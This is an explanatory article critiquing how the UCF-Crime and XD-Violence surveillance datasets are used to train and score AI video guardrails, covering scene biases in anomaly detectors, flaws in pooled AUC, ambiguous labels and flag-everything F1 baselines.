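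Every detector tended to give greyscale footage higher suspicion scores than colour footage, even though nothing was wrong in the greyscale footage. The values for colour against greyscale ran from 0.17 to 0.47, where 0.5 would mean no difference. At 0.17, the value for a detector called GS-MoE, the greyscale video scores higher in about 83% of pairs. Sharp footage scored higher than blurred footage (0.56 to 0.71), and indoor footage scored higher than outdoor footage. For most detectors, footage with few people scored higher than footage with many. The width of the view made almost no difference (0.45 to 0.54).

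Much of the bias seems to enter before anyone builds a detector. The detectors work on features from a backbone, a network that other researchers have already trained on large amounts of images or video, rather than on raw video. Abdulaziz and Bondarev trained the same minimal detector on features from three backbones, and it was biased in the same direction as the elaborate detectors on the same factors. With the backbone that GS-MoE uses, its value for colour was 0.22.

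Most greyscale footage in UCF-Crime was recorded at night or in infrared. Knowing that it is night may help predict burglary, so a security company might not mind much if a model relies on greyscale, but it is a poor reason to call a particular video harmful.

Crime videos also contain normal frames, and a detector that raises its score throughout a crime video raises it for those frames too. Any property that is more common among crime videos can therefore look like a bias. The audit covers both training and test videos. Abdulaziz and Bondarev call the audit descriptive, and it can't establish that greyscale by itself causes the higher scores.

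### How much these cues help with detection

A detector can respond to sharpness without gaining anything from it. To measure the gain, Abdulaziz and Bondarev went back to comparisons between anomalous and normal frames. In some pairs both frames come from sharp videos or both from blurred ones, while other pairs are mixed. The researchers dropped the mixed pairs and looked at how far the AUC changed:

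gap = AUC over all pairs − ½ × (AUC among sharp videos + AUC among blurred videos).

Across all the detectors and factors, the median size of the gap was only 0.004. If a detector relied heavily on sharpness, its gap would be large, because removing the mixed pairs would lower its AUC. The table lists the average gaps beside the responses to normal footage.

| Factor (group 1 / group 2) | Videos in each group | Bias-AUC on normal footage | Average gap in detection AUC |
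|---|---|---|---|
| Colour / greyscale | 757 / 142 | 0.17 to 0.47 | 0.027 |
| Sharp / blurred | 606 / 720 | 0.56 to 0.71 | 0.002 |
| Close / wide view | 535 / 652 | 0.45 to 0.54 | 0.000 |
| Outdoors / indoors | 302 / 403 | Below 0.5 | −0.002 |
| Few / many people | 764 / 384 | Mostly above 0.55 | −0.011 |

Colour is the exception, with a gap that was positive for every detector and reached 0.069 for one called TEVAD. An average gap of 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points, is small compared with the 30 or more points by which these detectors beat guessing, but it is several times the 0.4 or 0.5 points often reported as a new method's improvement over older ones.

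Sharpness is more surprising, because the detectors respond to it strongly but gain little from it. The results for a detector called UR-DMU show how this happens. Each cell gives the chance that the anomalous frame scores higher than the normal one.

| | Normal frame from a sharp video | Normal frame from a blurred video |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous frame from a sharp video | 0.794 | 0.905 |
| Anomalous frame from a blurred video | 0.689 | 0.845 |

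UR-DMU tends to score sharp footage higher, which makes one kind of mixed pair easier and the other harder. The two effects almost cancel, so the gap rounds to 0.000.

But they cancel only in an average over pairs. In use, someone has to choose a single cut-off for all recordings, so UR-DMU would tend to raise more false alarms in sharp footage and miss more crimes in blurred footage. Location can matter even more. When UR-DMU's anomalous frames came from homes and its normal frames from shops and other businesses, it ordered 90.3% of pairs correctly. With the locations reversed, the figure was 49.9%, no better than guessing. The gap for location was only −0.010.

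The small gaps are good evidence that no single factor on the list, apart from colour, inflates the detectors' overall scores. They do not rule out effects from combinations of factors or from properties that nobody annotated. Two sharp videos can still differ in city, camera and time of day, and Abdulaziz and Bondarev warn that most of the remaining comparisons are between different recordings.

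### What pooled AUC compares

The usual score on UCF-Crime is a pooled AUC, which measures how often a model scores an anomalous frame higher than a normal one, whether the two come from the same test video or different ones. *Look Inside Each Video* (Song and Lee, 2026) works out how much of this score depends on finding an event within a video.

Suppose video i has aᵢ anomalous frames and nᵢ normal ones, and the whole test set has A anomalous and N normal frames. That makes A × N pairs. The number of pairs in which both frames come from the same video is W, the sum of aᵢ × nᵢ over all videos. Pooled AUC is the share of pairs that the detector orders correctly, with a tie counting as half. Every pair lies either within one video or across two, so

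A × N × pooled AUC = W × within-video AUC + (A × N − W) × cross-video AUC.

Dividing by A × N, and writing w for the fraction W / (A × N), gives

pooled AUC = w × within-video AUC + (1 − w) × cross-video AUC.

The weight w depends on the labels and the lengths of the videos, and no detector can change it.

Suppose a test contains a robbery video with 2 anomalous and 8 normal frames, and an ordinary video with 32 normal frames. There are 2 × 40 = 80 pairs of one anomalous and one normal frame, of which 2 × 8 = 16 lie within the robbery video, so w is 0.2. A detector that gives every frame of the robbery video 0.9 and every frame of the ordinary video 0.1 does not identify when the robbery happens. Its within-video AUC is 0.5, because all 16 pairs are ties, but its cross-video AUC is 1, so its pooled AUC is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.90.

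Another detector scores the two robbery frames above every other frame in their video, but it scores half the frames of the ordinary video above both robbery frames. Its pooled AUC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60, much lower than that of the detector that cannot find the robbery.

The imbalance is far greater in real test sets because w shrinks as the number of videos grows. Using ten copies of each video in the example would cut w from 20% to 2%. Song and Lee found that within-video pairs make up between 0.071% (XD-Violence) and 0.388% (UCF-Crime) of all pairs across four widely used datasets. If a detector tested on UCF-Crime improved from random guessing to perfect ranking within videos while its cross-video AUC stayed the same, its pooled AUC would rise by at most 0.194 percentage points.

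#### One score for a whole video

Song and Lee then trained simple classifiers that give each video a single score, and copied that score to all its frames. The best reached a pooled AUC of 81.40% on UCF-Crime and 90.78% on XD-Violence, although none could identify when in a video an event occurred, because every frame had the same score. The original UCF-Crime detector, which used older features, had reached 75.4%.

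Even a perfect yes or no for each video would give a pooled AUC of only 81.57% on UCF-Crime and 84.93% on XD-Violence, because the normal frames in a crime video would get the same score as the anomalous ones. Using the correct labels to rank the videos by the share of their frames that are anomalous would raise the AUC to 92.95% and 95.46%, the highest values that one score per video can reach.

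Existing detectors behaved in much the same way. Song and Lee took the frame scores from 120 training runs, covering five methods on four datasets, and replaced every score in a video with that video's average. The median run kept 98.8% of its margin above the 50% expected from guessing. The loss was largest on UCF-Crime, where the median run kept 92.6%. Results also changed little for detectors based on vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in words. LAVAD, for example, went from 80.28% to 79.66% on UCF-Crime and from 85.40% to 85.32% on XD-Violence.

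Averages work well when many test videos contain no anomaly at all, as in UCF-Crime and XD-Violence, but the arithmetic alone does not guarantee this result. In a version of the ShanghaiTech test where every video contains an anomaly, a detector called TrajVAD-P fell from 88.59% to 61.92% after the same replacement.

Abdulaziz and Bondarev reached a similar conclusion by computing an AUC inside each UCF-Crime test video and averaging the results. The detector DSANet dropped from a pooled 89.44% to 69.81%, while GS-MoE, the best of those they tested, dropped from 91.58% to 86.79%. Some detectors therefore locate events much better than others with similar pooled scores.

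They also resampled the 290 test videos to see which differences between detectors would hold up. Among six detectors with the same backbone, pooled AUC reliably separated none of the 15 pairs, while within-video AUC separated five. A test set of this size is too small to rank models whose pooled scores differ by a fraction of a point.

None of these results proves that the detectors ignore crime. Pooled AUC cannot distinguish a model that recognises a fight and raises its score for the whole video from one that recognises a type of camera. Telling them apart requires footage of the same setting without the crime.

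### The same scenes without the crime

Such footage is hard to find, so Liu and colleagues generated it. They took still frames from abnormal training videos in UCF-Crime, at moments when nothing abnormal was happening, and used a video generator to continue each one as an ordinary scene. For instance, where the original showed an explosion, the generated video shows a cleaner walking around. The team checked the results by eye and produced 100 videos of about 15 seconds each. They call these "hard normal" videos, and any alarm on them is a false alarm.

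The table gives false alarm rates at a cut-off of 0.5. All the detectors trained on UCF-Crime with video-level labels, except the one in the last row, which had fuller labels.

| Detector | Ordinary UCF-Crime test | Hard normal videos |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-TSA | 5.5% | 100% |
| RTFM | 12.9% | 82.3% |
| PEL | 0.5% | 56.2% |
| VadCLIP | 2.4% | 44.2% |
| MGFN | 3.3% | 30.0% |
| UR-DMU | 1.1% | 18.0% |
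| UR-DMU with fuller labels | 0.5% | 13.6% |

The detectors seem to have learned to associate crime with the scenes where it appeared in training, as PEL did in the ShanghaiTech experiment. The last two rows are consistent with this, since fuller labels should help a model separate an event from its surroundings. At a stricter cut-off of 0.8, the false-alarm rate was zero to three decimal places for the version with fuller labels, but still 17.1% for the ordinary version.

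Some of the alarms may be reactions to the format, since generated video has oddities of its own and these clips are much shorter than most of UCF-Crime. CLIP-TSA flagged every clip at both cut-offs, which looks more like a reaction to the format than to a hundred separate scenes. Liu and colleagues used standard measures to show that their videos are closer to real surveillance footage than an earlier animated dataset is, but detectors may still be able to distinguish them from real footage. Videos generated in the same way from scenes in *normal* training footage would help test this. If the detectors did not flag those, memory of the crime scenes would be the likely explanation.

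### Clips that people cannot classify

Some of UCF-Crime's labels depend on facts that the footage does not show. Liu and colleagues asked new annotators to assign each of its 950 anomalous videos to one of 14 classes, including "normal". The annotators did not know that every video came from the anomalous half. They labeled at least 30% of the videos in each of the stealing, shoplifting and burglary classes as normal.

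In one example, someone puts clothes in a bag and walks out of view, perhaps to the till. In another, several people carry belongings out of a house with no sign of a break-in. In a third, a person takes boxes from a doorway and may well own them. Liu and colleagues accept that crimes took place in these videos, but say that nobody could tell from the video alone.

These three classes supply 39 of the 140 anomalous test videos. If a model flags the ambiguous ones much more often than it flags ordinary shopping, it must be using something other than a visible crime. That might be a subtle movement the annotators missed, but the type of camera or shop is at least as plausible. The model may also have been trained on the clip and its title, since the videos have been on the web for years. A very high score on these classes should therefore make a reader more suspicious of the test.

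The annotators also disagreed about timing. Liu and colleagues collected four sets of start and end times for the anomalous test videos in each dataset, including the original set. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance), was 0.51 for UCF-Crime and 0.68 for XD-Violence. Annotators mostly agreed on when an event began but differed over when it ended, and over whether to mark only the most striking moments or the whole episode, including the aftermath. In UCF-Crime, the typical spread between annotators was half a second for the start and almost six seconds for the end.

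### Whether the task itself is misframed

*Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* (Mumcu, Jones and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on anomaly detection has drifted away from its purpose. A surveillance camera usually watches one place, and what counts as unusual depends on that place and even on the part of it. In the paper's example, a fight is normal in a boxing ring but not among the spectators. Similarly, cars may park on only one side of a street. A model that learns from hundreds of unrelated videos can't pick up such local patterns, so it learns to recognise a list of familiar actions, such as fighting and burglary. On this view, UCF-Crime tests action recognition rather than anomaly detection.

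Their survey of 46 papers on the subject, from major computer vision and machine learning conferences in 2024 and 2025, supports the claim about drift. All 46 papers present methods intended mainly for use across many scenes. None of the methods models where in a scene an activity is normal, and 16 rely on a language model's built-in definition of normal.

Mumcu and colleagues also took four detectors that do well on UCF-Crime and tested them on StreetScene, a dataset from a single street where the anomalies include jaywalking and illegal parking. Three of the four need no special training, and their AUCs fell from 0.80–0.85 to 0.49–0.56, close to guessing. Two methods that learn from normal footage of that street reached 0.67.

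The fourth detector, VERA, fell from 0.86 to a reported 0.00, which exaggerates the failure. VERA labelled every frame normal, and a detector that gives every frame the same label scores 0.5 under the usual rule that a tie counts as half. The comparison also favours the single-street methods, which had seen the street before. Even so, it shows that a high score on UCF-Crime is weak evidence that a detector can spot a car in the wrong place.

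An AI guardrail receives uploads from cameras it has never seen, with no record of what is normal there, so it needs the general knowledge that Mumcu and colleagues find inadequate for surveillance. They accept that general models are useful where detecting common types of event is enough. But if they are right, a good score shows only that a model recognises the actions on the dataset's list, not that it can tell when the same action is harmless, as in the boxing ring.

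### What carries over to guardrails

A guardrail gives one verdict per video, so it doesn't need to detect when a robbery starts. Song and Lee's low within-video weights and the disagreement over end times are therefore problems for surveillance research but not for guardrail tests. The doubtful theft videos matter for both, because the annotators disagreed about each video as a whole.

Giving each video a single score also removes comparisons between parts of the same video, the only ones in which the setting stays fixed. In Song and Lee's equation, w becomes zero, and success depends entirely on telling one video from another. Suppose a test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless videos, and 70% of the harmful ones are greyscale but only 30% of the harmless ones are. A guardrail that flags every greyscale video has precision, recall and F1 scores of 70%.

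That is only slightly better than the 67% it would get by flagging everything. The small gaps in the scene-factor audit suggest that most of the obvious cues in UCF-Crime are also weak. A guardrail would need a much stronger cue, or many cues together, to get an excellent F1 score without recognising any crime.

All of these audits tested anomaly detectors, and guardrails could be more or less prone to the same biases. Video guardrails generally build on large vision-language models, which were trained on far more varied material than UCF-Crime and may have learned what a robbery looks like from thousands of other sources. But guardrails also depend on pretrained visual features, where Abdulaziz and Bondarev found much of the detectors' bias.

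Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LVLMs Truly Understand Video Anomalies?*, report that vision-language models judging anomalies tend to rely on which objects and phrases occur together in their training data. A model might associate a balaclava with robbery and overlook that the wearer is skiing. *FineVAU* (2026) tested five open models and found that they describe the setting of a video better than the anomalous event in it. They were also more likely to report normal events in abnormal videos than abnormal events in normal ones. If guardrails share that tendency, they will miss crimes more often than they raise false alarms, the error that Liu and colleagues saw in detectors.

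### How to audit a guardrail

The cheapest check would repeat the scene-factor audit with a guardrail in place of the detectors. Abdulaziz and Bondarev have released their annotations for UCF-Crime, so an auditor would only have to run the guardrail on the videos and compare the groups. Using only videos from the normal class would avoid the problem of quiet minutes in crime videos. Many guardrails answer only "harmful" or "unharmful", but the formula still works. If the guardrail flags a share p of the first group and a share q of the second, then

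bias-AUC = ½ + ½ × (p − q).

A guardrail that flags 10% of ordinary colour videos and 30% of ordinary greyscale ones has a bias-AUC of 0.40.

Such a comparison can't separate the effect of greyscale from the effects of whatever accompanies it, such as night and empty streets. An auditor can separate them by changing only one property of a clip. Turning a colour clip grey or blurring it slightly doesn't change whether it shows a crime, so the model's verdict should stay the same unless the change hides the event.

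Removing the event itself would be more revealing. *Exploring What Why and How* (2024) describes testing vision-language models this way, by cutting the anomalous part out of a video and asking the same questions again. If the answers stay the same, the model was probably not using the event. An auditor could test a guardrail the same way, using the event times in the two test sets to make the cuts, and count how many videos it still labels "harmful".

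Because annotators disagree so much about when a crime ends, the auditor should cut generously. Otherwise, an overturned car or an injured person may remain in view and justify flagging the video. The auditor should also cut an equally long quiet stretch from another copy of each video, to check that the editing alone does not change the guardrail's answer. If a guardrail flags 90 of 100 crime videos and still flags 85 of them after the crime is removed, it has learned more about the videos' surroundings than about the crimes.

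The last component would be matched pairs of clips that show the same place with and without a violent event. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on clips that look alike but differ in meaning, and report better detection, particularly where the right answer depends on the scene. For testing, staged footage like that in *Bus Violence* would avoid the oddities of generated video. A guardrail should get credit for a pair only if it flags the violent clip and passes the peaceful one. A model that relies on the setting alone would label both clips the same way and score zero.

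## How a surveillance clip becomes a "harmful request" in a guardrail test

Even a guardrail that used no shortcuts would only have shown that it recognises crimes on video, which *GuardReasoner-Omni* counts as detecting a harmful request. If the silent shop robbery were one of UCF-Crime's 150 robbery videos, its label would mean "this shows a robbery" in the surveillance dataset and "this is a harmful request" in the guardrail test.

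### From "anomalous" to "harmful"

Sultani and colleagues filed such clips under "Robbery", in the anomalous half of UCF-Crime. The label means that something abnormal happens on camera. Zhu and colleagues kept the official test sets of UCF-Crime and XD-Violence, and they score the guardrail on 290 videos from the first and 800 from the second. If the robbery clip is among the 290, it is used to test the guardrail. Otherwise it is available for training.

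The training set also contains text, images and other videos. It grew from 148,000 samples in the first version of the paper to 181,000 in the current one. The two crime datasets supply 5,564 samples, about 3% of the current total, if each of their training videos appears once.

Zhu and colleagues describe no relabelling between collecting the videos and producing explanations for the labels. An anomalous video becomes "harmful" and a normal one "unharmful". The prompt describes the model as a classifier of "interactions between humans and AI" that will receive a user's request and an assistant's response and must judge whether each is harmful. The robbery clip takes the place of the request, although the user has written nothing and no assistant has replied.

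In one of the paper's text examples, a user says they want to cheat in an exam and asks for the best way to do it. The guardrail's reasoning cites the stated intention and the request for help, then concludes that the intent is harmful. A silent robbery clip contains no such statement or request, so the guardrail has to base its verdict on the robbery itself.

The assistant's reply can also be ambiguous. In an image example, a user asks which religions are "wrong" according to a slogan on a shirt, and the reply reads "None". That could mean that no religion is wrong, or it could be a placeholder for a missing reply. The guardrail's explanation describes it as a refusal to produce discriminatory content, which would be a mistake if the assistant never answered.

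The guardrail also receives less of the clip than the original annotators saw. In training it gets one frame per second, up to 128 frames, each with at most about 50,000 pixels (the equivalent of a 224-by-224 square). An average UCF-Crime video lasts four minutes, so if the frames are evenly spaced, the cap leaves roughly one every two seconds, or one every five seconds in a ten-minute video. A punch can fall between two frames, but the label for the whole video is still "harmful". The guardrail must then learn to give that label from frames that don't show the punch, which is another way it can learn shortcuts.

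### Why the test is called prompt harmfulness detection

Zhu and colleagues list both datasets under "prompt harmfulness detection", a name that suits text guardrails. WildGuard, a text guardrail from the Allen Institute for AI, detects harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals, and its prompts are text that users have written. Zhu and colleagues kept the name when they added other media.

They treat pictures the same way as video. Their list for this task includes three image-only test sets with 3,607 items in total. It also includes 279 videos from the Fake Video Corpus, a collection of debunked and verified user videos for research on misinformation. A "harmful request" can therefore be an unsafe picture, footage of a robbery or a misleading video.

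In the current version, the test sets for prompt harmfulness detection contain 40,460 items. UCF-Crime and XD-Violence supply only 1,090 of them (2.7%), but 80% of the 1,369 items that consist of a video alone. The crime footage therefore largely determines the result for video without text, although it has little effect on an average over all items.

### How the guardrail learns the labels

The guardrail first learns from written reasoning and then from rewards. For the written reasoning, Zhu and colleagues use a larger "teacher" model, which in the first version was Qwen3-VL-235B, a vision-language model from Alibaba. The current procedure has three rounds:

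1. The teacher receives each input together with its correct labels, and writes reasoning that leads to them. For harmful cases, it must "find as many harmful elements as possible". It must not mention that it had the labels.
2. A judge model, which also has the labels, checks whether the reasoning is consistent, supports the labels, covers the harmful elements and stays faithful to the input.
3. The teacher revises any steps that the judge has criticised.

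After the teacher writes or revises its reasoning, a program checks that its labels match the ones it received. If they do not, the procedure starts again, and it discards the sample after three failed attempts.

Neither model can report that a label is wrong, although the judge has to identify a faulty step and explain how to fix it. Suppose a video of a lawful arrest is labeled "harmful". The teacher might write that several officers force a man to the ground and that the request therefore involves violence. If the judge accepts this, the guardrail learns both the wrong label and an argument for it. If the teacher instead concludes that the request is harmless, the program treats the right answer as an error.

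Discarding samples removes some bad labels, but only where the teacher's output contradicts its instructions three times in a row. It also leaves the test videos unchanged.

The problem could affect many samples, because 201 of the 810 anomalous videos in UCF-Crime's training set (25%) show road accidents (127), arrests (45) or explosions (29). For each of these videos that is in the guardrail's training data, the teacher has to explain why the user's request is harmful, even if nobody in the video commits a crime.

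#### Rewards for matching the label

In the second stage, the guardrail answers each training item eight times. Zhu and colleagues keep an item only if some of the answers match the labels and others do not. They drop items that the model always gets wrong, reasoning that it lacks the relevant knowledge. But a model that correctly judges an arrest harmless all eight times will also be marked wrong each time if the video is labelled "harmful". If its answers vary, the video stays in, and the rewards push the model towards that label.

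The first version of the paper gives the formula. An answer in the right format earns 0.5 for each matching label, one for the request and one for the reply. If either is wrong, the model gets a bonus for longer reasoning:

bonus = 0.2 × tanh(L / 300),

where L is the length of the answer in tokens (words or parts of words). The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the bonus never exceeds 0.2. Suppose the guardrail calls the arrest video harmless in an answer of 210 tokens and matches the label for the reply. It earns 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.62, while an answer that matches both labels earns 1. The bonus was meant to make the model think harder about its mistakes, but here the mistake is in the label. The current version has a reward for concise, correct answers with a target length of 250 tokens, and "correct" still means matching the labels.

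#### Why developers give the teacher the answer

Showing a teacher the correct label is a sensible way to keep its reasoning consistent with the data. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen et al., 2025) describes a guardrail for text, images, video and sound whose teachers also receive the labels. Compared with training on labels alone, adding the teachers' explanations raised the average F1 score on video from 79.8% to 81.4%, and scores on the other three media by 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points.

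Explanations therefore seem to help a guardrail learn its labels, but the comparison doesn't test whether those labels are correct. To test them, developers could ask the teacher for a verdict before showing it the label, and have people review the disagreements. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they asked new annotators to classify UCF-Crime videos without telling them that every video came from the anomalous half. Counting discarded samples by class would also show which labels the teacher had the most trouble justifying.

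### UCF-Crime's classes as hazards

The number of wrong labels depends on the hazard taxonomy. The MLCommons categories cover helping with or encouraging crimes, while a content-screening taxonomy can cover the depiction itself. *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) provides a content-screening taxonomy for a video guardrail. Its six categories are sexual content, harassment and bullying, violence and threats, misinformation, illegal or regulated activities, and hate and extremism.

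The table compares UCF-Crime's 13 classes with both. "Depiction only" means the class shows the kind of crime the category concerns, but a video of it is not a request for help with that crime. The matches are based on the class definitions, and some matches are debatable.

| UCF-Crime classes | Test videos | As a request (MLCommons) | As content to screen (SafeWatch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse, assault, fighting, shooting | 33 | Violent crimes: depiction only | Fits violence and threats |
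| Robbery | 5 | Violent or non-violent crimes: depiction only | Fits violence or illegal activities |
| Burglary, shoplifting, stealing | 39 | Non-violent crimes: depiction only | Fits illegal activities |
| Arson, vandalism | 14 | Non-violent crimes: depiction only | Fits illegal activities |
| Arrest | 5 | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Road accident | 23 | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Explosion, if accidental | 21 | Does not fit | Doubtful |

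No class fully fits the MLCommons categories. The annotators did not select or label videos for their value as instruction, though a clip of a skilful shoplifter might teach a viewer something. Ten classes, which contain 91 of the 140 anomalous test videos, fit content screening reasonably well. Road accidents do not fit, and Chen and colleagues test their guardrail on them separately, as a new policy outside their six categories.

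The other 49 videos, or 35% of the positives, show arrests, road accidents and explosions, where there may be nobody on camera committing a crime or intending harm. The exact share showing neither is uncertain because Sultani and colleagues do not give the cause of each explosion. Arrests and road accidents alone make up 20% of the positives. A driver in a road accident may also have been breaking the law, and an officer can use unlawful force during an arrest.

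The share rises further if we count the burglary, shoplifting and stealing videos that Liu and colleagues' annotators took for normal. If such videos also make up 30% of those classes in the test set, they add about 12 to the 49, making 61, or 44% of the positives.

#### What a perfect crime detector would score

Suppose a guardrail flags all 91 videos in the ten crime classes and nothing else. It makes no mistakes about which videos belong to those classes. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is only 91 / 140 = 65%, because it does not flag the accidents, arrests and explosions. Its F1 is

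2 × 1 × 0.65 / (1 + 0.65) = 79%.

To do better, a guardrail has to flag some of the remaining 49 videos as harmful requests, so it can lose points for correctly treating a car crash as an accident. The smaller model in the first version of *GuardReasoner-Omni* scored 90.24%. If it had flagged all 91 crime videos, 24 of the other 49 and no normal videos, it would have scored only 90.20%, so it must have flagged at least 25 of the 49.

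XD-Violence has the same problem with its car accidents and explosions. Counting videos by class would not show how many of its violent videos contain no deliberate violence, because a video labeled as a car accident may also be labeled as a shooting or a fight.

### Hazards that the footage leaves out

The footage also lacks most of the hazards on a guardrail's list. UCF-Crime has something to do with two of the twelve MLCommons categories, violent and non-violent crimes, and it covers only the parts of them that a camera can record. Several of the requests that a guardrail most needs to catch have no counterpart in it:

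- **Fraud.** A user might ask for a message that impersonates a bank.
- **Cyberattacks.** A user might ask for code that steals passwords.
- **Weapons design.** UCF-Crime shows people using guns, but it has no class for making weapons, let alone chemical or biological ones.
- **Self-harm advice.** Neither UCF-Crime nor XD-Violence has a class for self-harm, and even footage of it would not be a request for advice.

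Hate speech, invasions of privacy and the sexual exploitation of children are missing as well.

*LionGuard 2* (2025), which presents a multilingual text moderator, maps the categories of several text test sets onto its own. One of these sets separates requests for information about physical harm from requests for instructions, and does the same for scams and illegal items. Those categories depend on what the user wants, while UCF-Crime's classes, such as assault and shooting, depend on what happens on camera.

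Zhu and colleagues argue for a video guardrail partly because a guardrail that examines frames one at a time could miss a step-by-step tutorial on assembling a dangerous device, where the danger lies in the order of the steps. Such a video could help someone cause harm, but neither crime dataset has a class for instructional videos, so a high score on them is no evidence that a guardrail would catch the tutorial.

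The gap is smaller in the evaluation as a whole. Zhu and colleagues also test their guardrail on 12,280 written prompts from nine text benchmarks, which cover many of the missing hazards. The current list for the same task has another 4,661 items that combine text with video. They drew on *Video-SafetyBench* for the first version, which has 2,264 pairs of a generated video and a user's written request. Some of the requests are openly malicious, and others look harmless but lead to harmful behaviour.

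### How other guardrails use the footage

Several other teams use the same footage for different tasks. *BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system developed at the Chinese video company Kuaishou for moderating short video advertisements. It looks for problems such as exaggerated income claims. *SafeLens* (2026) describes a video guardrail trained and tested on data from SafeWatch.

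| Guardrail | Use of UCF-Crime and XD-Violence | What the guardrail judges |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni | Training and testing on both | Whether a user's request is harmful |
| OmniGuard | Training on 1,610 videos credited to the UCF-Crime paper | Whether an input is safe |
| SafeWatch | Testing on both | Which policies a video violates |
| BLM-Guard | Testing on both | Which policies an advertisement violates |
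| SafeLens | Neither as a separate training or test set | Which of seven categories a video belongs to |

OmniGuard's use of UCF-Crime is easy to miss because Zhu, Wen and colleagues call their source DCSASS. However, they credit it to Sultani and colleagues, and its 1,610 videos are exactly the number in UCF-Crime's training set. These videos make up less than 1% of OmniGuard's more than 210,000 samples. The team adopted SafeWatch's taxonomy to combine them with other video datasets, so the original classes do not carry over unchanged. The team did not test the guardrail on either crime dataset.

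GuardReasoner-Omni is the only one of these five guardrails whose developers present silent crime footage as a user's request. SafeWatch and BLM-Guard screen content, a task much closer to what the labels mean. Some mismatch remains, since an arrest is not an illegal activity and security-camera footage of a robbery is not a misleading advertisement. Yang and colleagues built a separate test for advertisements and use the crime footage only to check whether their system generalises beyond them.

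Researchers seem to keep using these datasets out of convention. Chen and colleagues criticise UCF-Crime and XD-Violence as narrow, but include them among five existing datasets "to be consistent with previous works". Yang and colleagues then use the same five and follow SafeWatch's procedure for unfamiliar policies. Each paper that reports results on a dataset gives the next team another reason to use it.

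Some developers want to move away from surveillance footage. *UNIVID* (2026), which describes a video moderation model, argues that existing benchmarks are often limited to surveillance or generated video and miss the variety of what people post. Its own test covers violence, sexual abuse, mental health, regulated activities and integrity.

### The case for using the footage

Developers have few alternatives to UCF-Crime and XD-Violence because public collections of harmful videos are scarce, and some have their own drawbacks. KuaiMod, for example, is limited to Chinese content and masks people's faces, according to the UNIVID paper. Zhu, Wen and colleagues could not train OmniGuard on SafeWatch's data because the training portion was not available at the time. UCF-Crime and XD-Violence are public, contain real events and have official test sets, so developers can compare results with years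 of earlier work.

A video uploaded without any text can also reasonably be considered a "request." It is all the user has sent, and a guardrail that checks inputs has to judge it. A provider may not want its assistant to process footage of a beating, whatever the user intends. On this reading, a "harmful request" is any input with harmful content, and the test measures how well a guardrail screens inputs for that content.

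Guardrails built for conversations may not treat a picture alone as a harmful request. Zhu, Wen and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, an earlier Meta guardrail for text and images, on three sets of pictures without text. It labelled every picture safe, so its F1 score was zero on all three sets. The researchers explain that Meta designed it for conversations that include images, and see the result as a sign that existing guardrails are narrow. But it may also have labelled the pictures safe because none came with a harmful request. The guardrail is useless to a provider that wants to screen every upload, but this test does not show how well it recognises harmful requests.

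Zhu and colleagues interpret their UCF-Crime result partly as a sign that their method also generalises to "physical anomalies". That phrase describes the test more accurately than "prompt harmfulness detection". They could make the task match that description by asking the guardrail about the video instead of the user's request. The new question would suit the robbery clip, but the arrests and road accidents would still need new labels.

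## What guardrail scores on these datasets show

In Zhu and colleagues' test, Qwen3-Omni-30B, a general-purpose Alibaba model for text, images, sound and video, has an F1 score of 0.00% on UCF-Crime and 0.34% on XD-Violence. It scores 69.91% on the video part of VA-SafetyBench, where a written request accompanies each video. Llama Guard 4 also scores much lower on UCF-Crime (8.16%) and XD-Violence (19.03%) than on VA-SafetyBench (77.01%). SafeQwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with an added classifier for harmful images, scores much higher on UCF-Crime (85.00%) and XD-Violence (81.52%) than on VA-SafetyBench (36.91%).

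Eight models have scores on all three sets. SafeLLaVA comes from the same developer as SafeQwen2.5-VL, and GuardReasoner-VL is an earlier guardrail from a team that shares members with Zhu and colleagues'. The paper does not include the calculation in the last row.

| Model | UCF-Crime (F1, %) | XD-Violence (F1, %) | VA-SafetyBench, video part (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.00 | 0.34 | 69.91 |
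| Llama Guard 4 12B | 8.16 | 19.03 | 77.01 |
| SafeQwen2.5-VL 7B | 85.00 | 81.52 | 36.91 |
| SafeLLaVA 13B | 78.46 | 77.52 | 37.46 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 68.22 | 85.19 | 85.62 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 76.13 | 86.33 | 79.48 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 3B | 89.58 | 95.07 | 84.45 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 89.86 | 95.86 | 91.36 |
| *Flagging every video* | *65.12* | *76.92* | *Depends on the share of harmful pairs* |

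Zhu and colleagues do not discuss the scores near zero, saying only that Qwen3-Omni's general abilities do not make it consistently strong at safety moderation. Their overview chart also hides the problem, because it averages the three sets of video without text for every model except Qwen3-Omni, whose average would be about 1%.

### The score for flagging everything

If a share p of the videos is harmful, a guardrail that flags all of them has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

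F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

In UCF-Crime, 140 of the 290 videos are anomalous, which gives 280 / 430 = 65.1%. In XD-Violence, 500 of the 800 videos are violent, which gives 1,000 / 1,300 = 76.9%.

Some scores that look respectable are only slightly better than the baseline of flagging everything. SafeLLaVA's 77.52% on XD-Violence is 0.6 points above it, and GuardReasoner-VL 3B's 68.22% on UCF-Crime is 3.1 points above. Qwen3-Omni and Llama Guard 4 fall far below the baseline on both datasets. So does HolmesVAD, an anomaly detector that Zhu and colleagues also tested, with 46.15% on UCF-Crime.

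A guardrail can score below the baseline and still be useful. One that flagged 63 of the 140 anomalous videos and no normal ones would have an F1 of 62%, yet most providers would prefer it to one that blocks every upload. Given the baseline, a score in the sixties or seventies on these datasets proves little about a guardrail.

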